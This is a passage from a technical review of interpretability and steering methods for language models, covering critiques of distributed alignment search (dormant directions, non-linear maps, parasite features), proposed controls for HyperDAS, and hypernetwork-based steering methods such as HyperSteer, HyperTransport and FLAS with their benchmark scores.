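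The mismatch also gives HyperDAS a way to add information. The swap depends on the difference between the hidden state at the end of one city's name and the hidden state in the middle of another's. This difference includes how the two cities' countries differ, but also anything that generally distinguishes the end of a name from the middle. This positional part is much the same for every pair of cities, so it works like a fixed vector added to the hidden state.

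A simple test would use the same prompt as both base and counterfactual. A swap that reads and writes at the same token would then change nothing, because the two hidden states are equal. The asymmetric HyperDAS would still overwrite part of the second-to-last token's hidden state with values from the last token's, so any effect on the output would come only from the mismatch in token positions. Sun and colleagues do not report this test.

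The symmetric variant of HyperDAS scored slightly higher than the asymmetric one on cities, so HyperDAS does not need to read and write at different tokens there. On verbs, the symmetric variant scored far lower. Either the asymmetric variant's high score on verbs depends on using different tokens, or the symmetric variant is harder to train.

### Dormant directions

DAS can also produce a misleading result with a single token and a fixed direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden neurons with the values

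h = (x, 0, x)

and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call its direction disconnected. The second would affect the output but is always 0, which makes its direction dormant. Only the third carries the input to the output.

The table shows the results for a base input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 5. A swap that transfers the input should change the output from 1 to 5.

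| Direction swapped | Hidden state after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Halfway between the first and second, (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last swap works as well as the correct one, although neither of its two neurons normally carries the input to the output. The swap reads the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected neuron and writes half of that difference into the dormant neuron. Swapping both neurons completely would give (5, 0, 1) and leave the output at 1.

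Makelov and colleagues then looked for such directions in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John, where the model has to identify which name appears twice. They used DAS at each of two sites to find a direction that carries the order of the names. The sites were the residual stream after layer 8 and the hidden layer of the MLP in layer 8, which earlier research had found to contribute little to this task. The hidden layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with only 768 entries, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions are disconnected.

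Each swap was scored by how much of the model's preference for the correct name it removed. A score above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average after the swap.

| Swap | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
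| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Makelov and colleagues found that most of the effect in the MLP depended on the disconnected part, which has no effect by itself. In the residual stream, the effect remained when they removed that part. They conclude that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion, which makes the illusion less of a concern for HyperDAS because it intervenes there.

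Makelov and colleagues show that swapping activations along one direction in an MLP is approximately equivalent to a rank-one change to its weights. A rank-one edit can therefore activate a dormant direction, whether or not the layer stores the fact being edited. This may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where causal tracing had not located them.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

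Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They argue that a direction the model really uses may also have a disconnected part, because hidden states vary in certain directions across inputs and not all of this variation need affect the next layer. On this view, a disconnected part reflects the network's geometry and does not make the feature false.

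They support this with the same toy network. The third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that using only the connected part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The correct direction would therefore count as an illusion by the test that Makelov and colleagues used.

The calculation is flawed because the connected part has a length of only 0.45, while the DAS formula requires directions of length 1. After rescaling, the connected part becomes (0, 0.89, 0.45), and the swap gives (1, 1.6, 1.8), with an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. Rescaling therefore removes the discrepancy, which Wu and colleagues expect it to increase. The halfway direction has the same connected part up to scale, so it also passes. With only one output, the toy network is too simple for this test to distinguish the correct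 direction from the misleading one, but the general argument about geometry does not depend on this example.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against the evidence from GPT-2. The direction in the MLP changed only 4.2% of answers, although the model gets 91.6% right, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They also point out that the preference measure can be misleading, because a swap that lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure because several components usually contribute to an answer, and three components that each remove half of the preference could together reverse it.

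Wu and colleagues also criticise an experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Training this way may only find a direction that produces one particular answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training DAS on many examples and testing it on different ones. In their own experiments with GPT-2, a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 changed the answer as predicted in about 70% of cases, while a direction in the MLP did so in about 4%. The two groups therefore agree on where the information is but still disagree about what the direction in the MLP means.

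### The non-linear representation dilemma

In the toy network, a single linear direction misleads DAS. More flexible methods have a more general problem. Many of them use an alignment map φ, an invertible function that maps a hidden state to new coordinates. In DAS, φ is a rotation. The intervention replaces some coordinates of φ(h) with those of φ(ĥ), then applies the inverse of φ to get a new hidden state.

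Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any one-to-one function, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer.
- At every layer, some hidden state produces each possible output.
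- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

After a swap, the new coordinates usually form a combination that no actual input produces. The inverse of φ can send each such combination to any hidden state, including one that gives the desired output. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore act as a lookup table, with the right effect on every pair of inputs because the map itself contains the algorithm.

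The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find one. On a task from the original DAS work that involves comparing two pairs of objects, linear maps did worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones. This difference disappeared with a flexible map, so conclusions about where a network stores a variable can depend on the map. Even in a network with random weights, interventions using the most flexible map produced the same output as the algorithm over 80% of the time.

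They repeated the test with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly in untrained models of every size. These maps also matched it in the fully trained smaller models, though less accurately. In the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model began to perform the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task.

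A linear map will miss any concept that the model represents non-linearly, but if the map can be arbitrarily complex, a match is not evidence about the model. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a level of complexity between these extremes. The non-linear extensions of DAS that did well in the BlackboxNLP shared task have the same problem.

### Parasite features

Restricting the map to linear functions does not completely solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes spurious features that linear maps can find. A parasite feature combines two directions that are unrelated in the model's own computation. One, the discriminative direction, separates inputs that have some property from inputs that don't. Moving a hidden state along the other, the steering direction, changes the output.

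The main example links the gender of a sentence's subject to the number of its verb. The verb should be "is" after both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", but the spurious algorithm requires "are" after "woman".

An intervention can create a connection that the model itself lacks. Suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and later layers ignore it. The second is −1 in both sentences and controls the verb, which is "is" for negative values and "are" for positive ones. A linear map can measure the difference in the first entry and add it to the second. Swapping from "woman" into "man" then raises the second entry from −1 to 1, which changes the verb to "are". The model appears to use gender to choose the verb, although only the linear map connects them.

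Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always do this if the two directions exist, do not coincide and satisfy

gap / spread > (max + s) / (2d)

Here s is how far along the steering direction a hidden state must be to determine the output, max is the farthest any ordinary hidden state lies along it, and gap is the smallest distance between an ordinary hidden state and s. Along the discriminative direction, the two classes of input lie on opposite sides of zero, each more than d away, and spread is the largest difference within a class. The map multiplies differences along this direction by a factor that must be large enough for a swap between classes to change the output, but small enough that a swap within a class does not. The inequality guarantees that such a factor exists.

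Rotations, as in DAS, can also find parasite features, but the classes have to be farther apart because a rotation cannot amplify the difference between them. In the example, swapping along the direction (0.71, 0.71) raises the second entry only from −1 to 0, which is not enough to change the verb. If the first entry were −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", the same swap would raise the second entry to 1, and the verb would change.

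Sutter and colleagues used a rotation followed by a two-dimensional linear map. In Pythia-1B and Qwen2-1.5B, this made gender control the verb in new test sentences more consistently than a rotation alone did. In GPT-2 Medium, a rotation alone worked just as well. At its best layer, it raised the odds of the intended verb form by a factor of about 13.

Nobody would propose that gender determines whether an English verb is singular or plural. The second task is more worrying because it comes from MIB, and researchers had considered its feature plausible. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might represent the fact that the units add up to more than 9, so a one must be carried. If so, replacing this information with that from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

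The two-dimensional linear map found a feature that behaved this way at layer 20. Three observations suggest that it is a parasite:

- Removing both dimensions reduced the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1% on average.
- The same information about carrying could be made to change the answer by any number from 1 to 10, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. Only a change of 10 makes sense for a carry.
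- Hidden states with and without a carry lay in a region where the model gave its normal answer. To change the answer, the intervention had to move them at right angles to the line that separated the two groups.

By contrast, for a real feature that tracks whether a subject is singular or plural, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. The evidence from removal is inconclusive because other parts of a model can compensate for a missing component. Llama-3.1-8B may also have a real carry feature that it represents non-linearly.

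Sutter and colleagues describe Makelov's dormant directions as a special case of parasite features. In a parasite feature, the model may use the discriminative direction elsewhere, and the steering direction may be active on other inputs. In such cases, removing only the disconnected part of a direction would not expose the problem.

### What restrictions and new data can establish

Successful interventions can still be informative despite these results. Flexible maps could match an algorithm in models that had not learned the task, but linear maps became more accurate as the model's ability rose. A match under a restricted map is therefore better evidence that the model itself uses the algorithm, because the map has less capacity to supply it.

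Testing on new data also helps. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their flexible maps failed on the new names because they had learned something about particular names instead of a general mechanism. But passing such a test is not enough. *Parasite Features* includes a task in which a map makes the topic of a review control its sentiment, so that "positive" goes with entertainment and "negative" with food. The test sentences used nouns and adjectives absent from training, yet the intervention still made the intended sentiment about 37 times more likely relative to the other.

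Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that researchers match their claims to their evidence. A successful intervention supports the claim that changing this part of the model changes its behaviour on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that the part is the only mechanism behind that behaviour, or that the result will hold for other prompts. Several explanations may fit the results equally well, and only further kinds of intervention can rule some of them out.

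HyperDAS resembles the restricted methods in that it makes a linear swap for a given pair of prompts, but it chooses the subspace with a large non-linear network that can read both prompts. This gives it some control over what it adds to the hidden state. If the base and counterfactual states differ by (4, 0), swapping along (0.71, 0.71) adds (2, 2), which includes a push at right angles to the difference as large as the part along it. DAS has to use the same direction for every pair of prompts, while HyperDAS can choose a direction that gives a useful push for each pair. Its single reflection can replace only one of the 128 dimensions, but the new dimension can point anywhere outside the shared subspace.

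The version of HyperDAS without cross-attention provides the best evidence that the method does not rely on choosing a different subspace for each pair of cities. Its concept encoding depends only on the description, so it has to use the same subspace for every pair. Its Cause score was nearly as high as the full version's, which suggests that choosing a subspace for each pair contributes little to changing the targeted attribute, although it may help to leave other attributes unchanged. The version without cross-attention could still have found a parasite feature, as DAS can.

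### Controls for a hypernetwork

One control is to train HyperDAS on a target model with random weights. Random weights encode no facts about cities or laureates, so any success in transferring their attributes must come from the hypernetwork. HyperDAS could memorise the answers, since nearly every entity in the test data also appears in the training data. Its score on the random model would show how much it can achieve through memorisation. Even DAS needs this control, because it has sometimes scored above chance on random networks, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* notes.

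RAVEL would need some adaptation, because it uses only prompts that the target usually answers correctly, and a random model answers almost none correctly. Researchers could instead keep Llama3-8B and train HyperDAS on a link that the model should not have, as in *Parasite Features*, such as making a laureate's gender determine the model's answer about their field. If this worked as well as training on a real attribute, a high Cause score would be little evidence that HyperDAS had found a feature rather than created one.

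A second control is to withhold entities and concepts from training. Testing on new cities would rule out simple memorisation, but withholding a whole attribute is a stricter test. If HyperDAS had never been trained to change a city's time zone, it could not have learned to push the target model towards particular time zones. If it could still change the time zone when given only a description of the attribute, that would be good evidence that it had learned something about how the target model organises attributes.

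Training HyperDAS several times from different random starting points would show whether it finds the same tokens and subspaces each time. Two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space overlap by 128/4,096, or about 3%, on average, where 100% means they are identical. If separate runs scored similarly but their subspaces overlapped by little more than 3%, many different subspaces would work about equally well, and there would be no reason to call any one of them the feature.

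Finally, researchers can compare the altered hidden states with those the model produces at the same token and layer on ordinary text. A large difference suggests that the intervention has activated something dormant. A small difference is less informative, because a parasite feature can move a hidden state to a region that the model normally uses for other inputs. Researchers can also remove the subspace, for example by setting its coordinates to their average values. If the subspace encodes which country a city is in, the model should then have trouble naming the country but not the city's other attributes.

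The table shows which controls researchers have run on HyperDAS and on related methods.

| Control | HyperDAS | Related methods |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts | Yes | Yes, for MDAS |
| Same token for reading and writing | Yes, in the symmetric variant | Built into standard DAS |
| Random target model | Not reported | Yes, for linear and flexible maps |
| Implausible link between attributes | Not reported | Yes, for rotations and linear maps |
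| New entities | Not reported | Yes, for MDAS and flexible maps |
| New attribute, from its description | Not reported | Not possible for DAS, which trains on each concept |
| Repeated training runs | Not reported | Yes, for linear and flexible maps |
| Removing the subspace | Not reported | Yes, for the carry feature |
| Removing the disconnected part | Not reported | Yes, for DAS in GPT-2 |

The two easiest missing controls to run would be removing the subspace and swapping a prompt with itself, because neither requires training another hypernetwork.

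## Generating steering interventions from a written instruction

The controls for HyperDAS would test whether it has found a mechanism that the target model already uses. Steering aims to make a model's output show a chosen concept or behaviour, so an intervention that creates a new mechanism is as useful as one that finds an existing one. Since 2025, researchers have built several networks that generate steering interventions from a short written instruction.

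### The cost of one vector per concept

The usual method adds a steering vector Δ to the hidden state at one layer, at every token position:

h ← h + αΔ

The number α sets the strength of the steering. DiffMean, a simple method, runs the target model on texts that express a concept and on texts that don't, then uses the difference between the average hidden states as the steering vector. Another method, ReFT-r1, learns the vector by gradient descent through the frozen target model.

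Either way, each vector works for only one concept. A new concept needs new example texts, and ReFT-r1 also needs a new training run. In *HyperSteer*, Sun and colleagues estimate that one run takes about 666 trillion arithmetic operations. At that rate, vectors for 16,000 concepts would require about 10.7 million trillion operations and, with 144 example texts per concept, 2.3 million texts.

With a trained hypernetwork, a new concept requires only a description and a forward pass.

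### How AxBench scores a steered answer

The standard test for these methods is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). Its concepts are labels of sparse autoencoder features in Google's Gemma-2 models, taken from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues such features. One label is "references to Java interfaces and their implementations". The benchmark has a set of 500 concepts and a larger set of about 16,000. Each concept has 144 training examples, half of which express it.

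For each concept, the steered model answers ten everyday instructions that have nothing to do with it. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, gives every answer 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three questions:

- C: does the answer express the concept?
- I: does it follow the instruction?
- F: is it fluent?

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any of them is 0:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

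*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives a scored example from its steering method, FLAS. The concept was "numbers and their related formatting in data representation", and the instruction asked how to take care of a wooden table. The steered answer numbered its steps and gave a humidity range in per cent. It received C = 2, I = 2 and F = 1, for a harmonic mean of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. Without steering, the model gave ordinary advice and received C = 0, I = 2 and F = 1. The harmonic mean of those scores is 0, while the arithmetic mean would be 1.

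Prompting is the main alternative to steering. GPT-4o-mini turns the concept into an instruction, which goes before the user's question in the target model's prompt. In the table example, the prompted model's answer compared wood care to "a number's precise digits", and the judge gave the answer 0 for the concept.

The score does not measure accuracy. Another FLAS answer, about why city dwellers see few stars, scored 1.2 partly because it included figures such as "181,000 artificial lights" and "$1,200 in damages", which look invented. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the feature labels lean towards concepts visible in single tokens, so the benchmark tests broader behaviours less well. The scores may also be biased towards some methods. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training texts for HyperSteer, and Sun and colleagues found that these texts led to better scores than texts written by Gemma itself.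 They suggest that the judge may give higher scores to writing that resembles its own. Prompting would not benefit in the same way because it involves no training on such texts.

In AxBench, the sparse autoencoders that supplied the concepts steered poorly, scoring 0.151 on Gemma-2-2B. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this score understates how well sparse autoencoders can steer. They selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure, and the autoencoders then scored close to a LoRA adapter trained for each concept.

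### What HyperSteer reads

HyperSteer takes a steering prompt s, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", and a base prompt x, such as "Explain how to sort lists of numbers." Its hypernetwork is a copy of the target model with the last few layers removed. Unlike the target, this copy continues to train. A multilayer perceptron converts the hidden state at the last layer and last token of the steering prompt into a vector:

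Δ = H(s, x) = MLP(h at the last layer and last token)

The target adds Δ to the residual stream after layer 20, at every position. Sun and colleagues built three variants, which differ in what the hypernetwork can read:

- The no-context variant reads only the steering prompt, so it produces the same direction for a concept whatever the user asks.
- The in-context variant reads the steering prompt followed by the text of the base prompt.
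- The cross-attention variant reads the steering prompt and the target's hidden states at layer 20 from its run on the base prompt, a simpler form of the cross-attention in HyperDAS.

The training loss is the ordinary language-modelling loss on a text y that answers the base prompt and expresses the concept:

L(φ) = −Σᵢ log p( yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁ ; h ← h + H(s, x; φ) )

Unlike in HyperDAS, the label is a whole answer instead of a single token, and the loss has no counterpart to RAVEL's Iso examples. The loss therefore penalises a vector for changing unrelated behaviour only when the change makes y less likely.

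### HyperSteer's scores on AxBench

The table compares the variants with other methods. Held-in scores use concepts from the training data with new base prompts, and held-out scores use 500 concepts absent from training. ReFT-r1, DiffMean and the LoRA adapters have no held-out scores because they train separately on each concept.

| Method | 2B held-in | 2B held-out | 9B held-in | 9B held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
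| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | – | 0.602 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| DiffMean | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |
| HyperSteer, no context | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, in-context | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, cross-attention | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |

On familiar concepts, the best variant scores about as well as prompting. On new ones, it reaches 80% of prompting's score on the smaller model and 86% on the larger. Its vectors for new concepts still outscore the ReFT-r1 vectors, which were trained on examples of the concepts they were tested on.

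The no-context variant isolates the effect of amortisation. On the 2B model, its held-in score of 0.512 is almost the same as ReFT-r1's 0.509, so predicting a vector works about as well as training one if the concept was in the training data. On new concepts, the score falls to 0.373. Most of the cross-attention variant's advantage must therefore come from fitting the vector to the prompt. Fitting it this way has the same drawback for interpretability as in HyperDAS, because there may be no single direction that stands for the concept.

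Sun and colleagues also trained HyperSteer on sets of 10 to about 16,000 concepts. Each tenfold increase in the number of concepts raised the held-out score by roughly the same amount. The cross-attention variant scored highest at every size.

Their ablations used a small test set of ten concepts and one pass through the training data.

| Version | Held-in | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention, 20 blocks | 0.733 | 0.623 |
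| Cross-attention, 8 blocks | 0.721 | 0.610 |
| Cross-attention, 2 blocks | 0.707 | 0.549 |
| Cross-attention, random initial weights | 0.601 | 0.582 |
| No context, language-modelling loss | 0.517 | 0.340 |
| No context, imitation of ReFT-r1 vectors | 0.511 | 0.375 |

Starting the hypernetwork from the target model's own weights helped, mainly on familiar concepts, whereas HyperDAS gained nothing from a similar start. Adding blocks to the hypernetwork helped more with new concepts than with familiar ones.

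The last two rows compare end-to-end training with imitation. The imitation loss measures the difference between the generated vector and the vector Δ* that ReFT-r1 learned for the same concept:

L_imitation = 1 − cos(Δ, Δ*) + ‖Δ − Δ*‖²

The two losses gave similar results, although end-to-end training worked better on unseen tasks for Text-to-LoRA. The losses may have performed similarly here because reversing a steering vector changes its effect, unlike reversing a DAS direction, so separate ReFT-r1 runs are less likely to give contradictory targets.

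With only ten concepts, however, small differences could easily be chance, including the gap of 0.035 between imitation and end-to-end training on new concepts. In the FLAS experiments, average scores for individual concepts had a standard deviation of about 0.24, which would give a ten-concept average a standard error of about 0.08. Testing every version on the same ten concepts removes only some of this noise.

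### When training HyperSteer pays off

The largest HyperSteer has almost exactly as many parameters as Gemma-2-2B, so it is expensive to train. Sun and colleagues measured how much computation it needed to match ReFT-r1's loss on ten concepts from the training data. They divided this by the number of training concepts, c, and fitted a curve to the results, in trillions of operations per concept:

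cost(c) = 87.7 + 1,521 · e^(−0.0034c)

The formula gives about 1,558 for 10 concepts, more than twice ReFT-r1's 666, and 138 for 1,000 concepts. The two methods require the same amount of computation at about 284 concepts, and with thousands of concepts HyperSteer requires less than a seventh as much as ReFT-r1. These figures cover only the training needed to match ReFT-r1, and HyperSteer's best scores may have required more.

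After training, HyperSteer runs once per user prompt. Jin and colleagues report that this raises Gemma-2-2B's prompt processing time from 35 to 124 milliseconds but barely affects the time to generate each new token.

### No clear geometry among the vectors

A set of generated vectors could in principle reveal how the target model organises concepts. Sun and colleagues used the cross-attention variant to generate 250 vectors for each of ten held-out concepts and plotted them in two dimensions. Vectors for the same concept were similar, but vectors for different concepts also resembled each other, apparently because the prompts shared wording and structure. Vectors from the no-context variant, which the base prompt cannot influence, were much less similar between concepts.

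The researchers then looked for further structure among the vectors for a single concept, which would show how the intervention adapts to different prompts. Their initial experiments found none, which they think may be because the prompts were too similar. The attention patterns are not much more informative, since at every layer of the hypernetwork nearly all the steering prompt's tokens attend to the same few tokens of the base prompt.

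Later work has replaced the written instruction with other inputs. *VISTA* (2026) uses a hypernetwork with 2.4 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of HyperSteer's. The hypernetwork takes an estimate of a person's values, inferred from a few survey answers, and outputs a vector that makes Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer further questions as that person would. Every vector has length 1, so people's vectors differ only in direction.

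### HyperTransport: steering image generators

Maiorca, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTransport*, apply the same idea to models that generate images from text. A user might want a picture of a rubber duck in a fountain, in the style of Caravaggio. HyperTransport rescales and shifts the internal activations of the image generator. For a vector of activations a, the intervention is

a ← (1 − λ)a + λ(w ⊙ a + b)

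The hypernetwork generates w and b, and the user chooses a strength λ between 0 and 1. For an activation a = 2, with w = 0.5 and b = 3, the full map gives 0.5 × 2 + 3 = 4. A strength of 0.25 then gives 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5. If every entry of w is 1, the formula becomes a + λb, which is ordinary steering with a vector.

To produce w and b, HyperTransport works as follows:

1. A language model writes 32 image descriptions that fit the concept.
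2. CLIP, a frozen network trained to match images with captions, converts each description into a vector.
3. HyperTransport averages the 32 vectors.
4. A multilayer perceptron takes the average, together with learned embeddings that identify a layer, and outputs w and b for that layer.

The same perceptron serves every layer, as in the shared generators of Ha and colleagues. For the image generator DMD2, the hypernetwork has 5.9 million parameters and controls 256 layers. It can be this small because CLIP already represents the concept.

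Training does not require a correct image for each prompt. It compares two collections of activations, one from neutral prompts with steering and one from descriptions of the concept without steering. For each neuron, the loss sorts both sets of values and averages the differences:

W = (1/n) Σᵢ | â₍ᵢ₎ − a₍ᵢ₎ |

Here â₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest steered value and a₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest target value. If the steered values are 3, 1 and 2 and the target values are 5, 2 and 3, the sorted lists are (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 5). The differences are 1, 1 and 2, so the loss is 4/3. This loss is the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the values must move to turn one collection into the other. HyperSteer, by contrast, needs a written answer for every training prompt, so Maiorca and colleagues could not train it on their data for a direct comparison.

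HyperTransport was trained on 618 visual concepts and tested on 158 others. The closest comparison is LinEAS, which fits a separate map of the same kind to each concept and was trained on the test concepts. Both fidelity scores in the table come from CLIP. Prompt fidelity measures how well an image matches the original prompt, and concept fidelity measures how well it matches the concept.

| Image generator | Method | Prompt fidelity | Concept fidelity | Time per new concept |
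|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMD2 | No steering | 0.467 | 0.204 | – |
| DMD2 | Prompting | 0.446 | 0.262 | – |
| DMD2 | LinEAS | 0.431 | 0.278 | 936 s |
| DMD2 | HyperTransport | 0.416 | 0.280 | 0.26 s |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | No steering | 0.440 | 0.213 | – |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | Prompting | 0.416 | 0.261 | – |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | LinEAS | 0.398 | 0.264 | 543 s |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | HyperTransport | 0.390 | 0.266 | 0.08 s |

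HyperTransport matched LinEAS at steering toward the concept but lost a little of the original prompt. Training it took about 64 GPU-hours, while fitting LinEAS to the 618 concepts would take about 170. HyperTransport therefore takes less compute than LinEAS beyond about 230 concepts, which is close to the estimate for HyperSteer.

The comparison with prompting is more mixed. In a study, 19 judges first decided whether each image was faithful to its prompt, then compared pairs of images on how well they showed the concept. When both images were faithful and a judge had a preference, HyperTransport won 30 of 41 times. But on DMD2, judges found 44% of its images faithful, compared with 58% for prompting. In more than half of all comparisons, judges had no preference. The prompting method was also basic, since it only added the concept's name to the prompt. On FLUX.2 [klein], a newer image generator,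 prompting had slightly higher concept fidelity than HyperTransport (0.271 compared with 0.267).

HyperTransport has a clearer advantage in controlling strength. As λ increased from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, the match between DMD2's images and the requested style rose from 0.196 to 0.202, 0.225, 0.263 and 0.307. Asking for "25%" or "75%" of a style in the prompt made almost no difference. Because CLIP represents images and text in the same space, HyperTransport can also take a reference image instead of a description, but concept fidelity then drops from 0.280 to 0.257.

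The method applies the same map at every location in an image, so it suits overall properties such as style and lighting but cannot edit a single object. Training also takes a great deal of compute for the largest image generators, because the gradient has to pass through them.

### FLAS: changing a hidden state in several steps

HyperSteer adds one vector to every token's hidden state. In FLAS (flow-based activation steering), Jin and colleagues move each hidden state along a path instead. A network v, called a velocity field, takes the current hidden state h, a time t and the concept description c, and outputs the direction and speed of movement:

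dh/dt = v(h, t, c)

The path starts from the original hidden state at time 0 and ends at time T, the flow time, which sets the strength of the steering. FLAS approximates the path with N straight steps, a procedure known as Euler's method:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) · v(hₖ, kT/N, c), for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1

The target model's remaining layers then continue from h_N.

If the velocity is always the same vector δ(c), each of the N steps adds (T/N)δ(c), and the result is

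h_N = h + Tδ(c)

This is ordinary steering with a vector, where T takes the place of the strength α. A path can bend only if the velocity changes along the way. For example, suppose a hidden state starts at (0, 0), with a velocity of (1, t) and a flow time of 3. In three steps, the velocities are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the state moves to (1, 0), then (2, 1), then (3, 3). A single step uses only the initial velocity and ends at (3, 0).

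The velocity field is one transformer block. It uses cross-attention to read the concept description and self-attention to read the hidden states at earlier positions. A frozen copy of the target model's first two layers encodes the description. For Gemma-2-2B, the block has 97.6 million trainable parameters, while HyperSteer has 2.62 billion, about 27 times as many.

Training uses the same language-modelling loss as HyperSteer, with a flow time drawn at random between 0.5 and 2 so that users can later vary the strength. A second loss term penalises velocities that point the same way for different concepts:

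L = L_LM + 0.1 · (average cosine similarity between the final velocities of different concepts)

Without this term, the velocity field can settle early in training on a single direction for all concepts.

With three steps and a flow time of 2, FLAS scored 1.025 on held-in concepts and 1.015 on held-out concepts with Gemma-2-2B, and 1.185 and 1.113 with Gemma-2-9B. With the smaller model, its score barely fell on held-out concepts, while HyperSteer's fell from 0.742 to 0.608. Held-out scores kept rising with more training concepts and passed the prompting score somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts.

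Jin and colleagues describe FLAS as the first learned method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench. On the smaller model, FLAS scores 1.015 and prompting 0.762. On the larger one, the lead is only 0.022, and the test does not support a firm conclusion. The original list of held-out concepts was not public, so the researchers drew their own 100 concepts and copied the other methods' scores from earlier papers. Prompting needs no training, yet its scores on the held-in and held-out lists in the HyperSteer experiments differed by 0.016 on the larger model and 0.031 on the smaller, so the choice of concepts alone could produce a lead of 0.022. On the other hand, FLAS used the same strength for every concept, while AxBench selects the best strength for each concept when it tests other steering methods.

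FLAS is also slower than HyperSteer for all but the shortest answers. Its block runs three times for every new token, which raises the time per token on Gemma-2-2B from 34 to 52 milliseconds. HyperSteer's delay occurs only once, at the start. By these figures, HyperSteer becomes faster overall after about four tokens. A 128-token answer takes about 4.4 seconds without steering, 4.6 with HyperSteer and 6.7 with FLAS. Jin and colleagues expect optimised code to roughly halve the extra time per token.

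### Whether the curved paths mean anything

The next table shows how FLAS performed on held-out concepts when parts of FLAS were removed or changed. The full version's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.968 to 1.060.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full version, 3 steps | 1.015 |
| 1 step | 0.837 |
| 2 steps | 0.970 |
| 10 steps | 1.020 |
| 3 blocks instead of 1 | 0.996 |
| Without self-attention | 0.969 |
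| Without the penalty on similar velocities | 0.932 |
| Without cross-attention to the concept | 0.109 |

Jin and colleagues conclude from the paths of the ten-step version that effective steering needs several steps along a curved path. The late steps pointed in similar directions (cosine similarities above 0.7), but the early steps differed from them (below 0.25). The paths for all concepts began in a shared direction, then turned towards separate regions. The total change also varied from token to token, with an average similarity of 0.29. The researchers suggest that common assumptions about the geometry of hidden states may be incomplete.

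The variation between tokens affects the target model, because each token's hidden state receives a different change. The target processes only the final state, not the intermediate ones, so a straight path to the same end point would have the same effect on the output. The curvature therefore reflects how the trained block reaches that end point, and does not show that the target's hidden states have a curved structure.

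Extra steps may help only because they add computation. With three steps, the hidden state passes through the block three times, which makes FLAS a deeper network. A fairer test of the claim would give a one-step version three different blocks, but the ablations add blocks only to the three-step version.

More than half of FLAS's lead over HyperSteer doesn't depend on multiple steps. HyperSteer scored 0.608, the one-step version of FLAS scored 0.837, and the full version scored 1.015. The one-step version still changes each token separately, which probably explains part of its improvement over HyperSteer.

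### UniSteer: learning what hidden states look like

*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a velocity field with a written condition, such as "Be helpful". It trains the field to generate hidden states like those the target produces under that condition, whereas FLAS learns which changes make the target produce the desired text.

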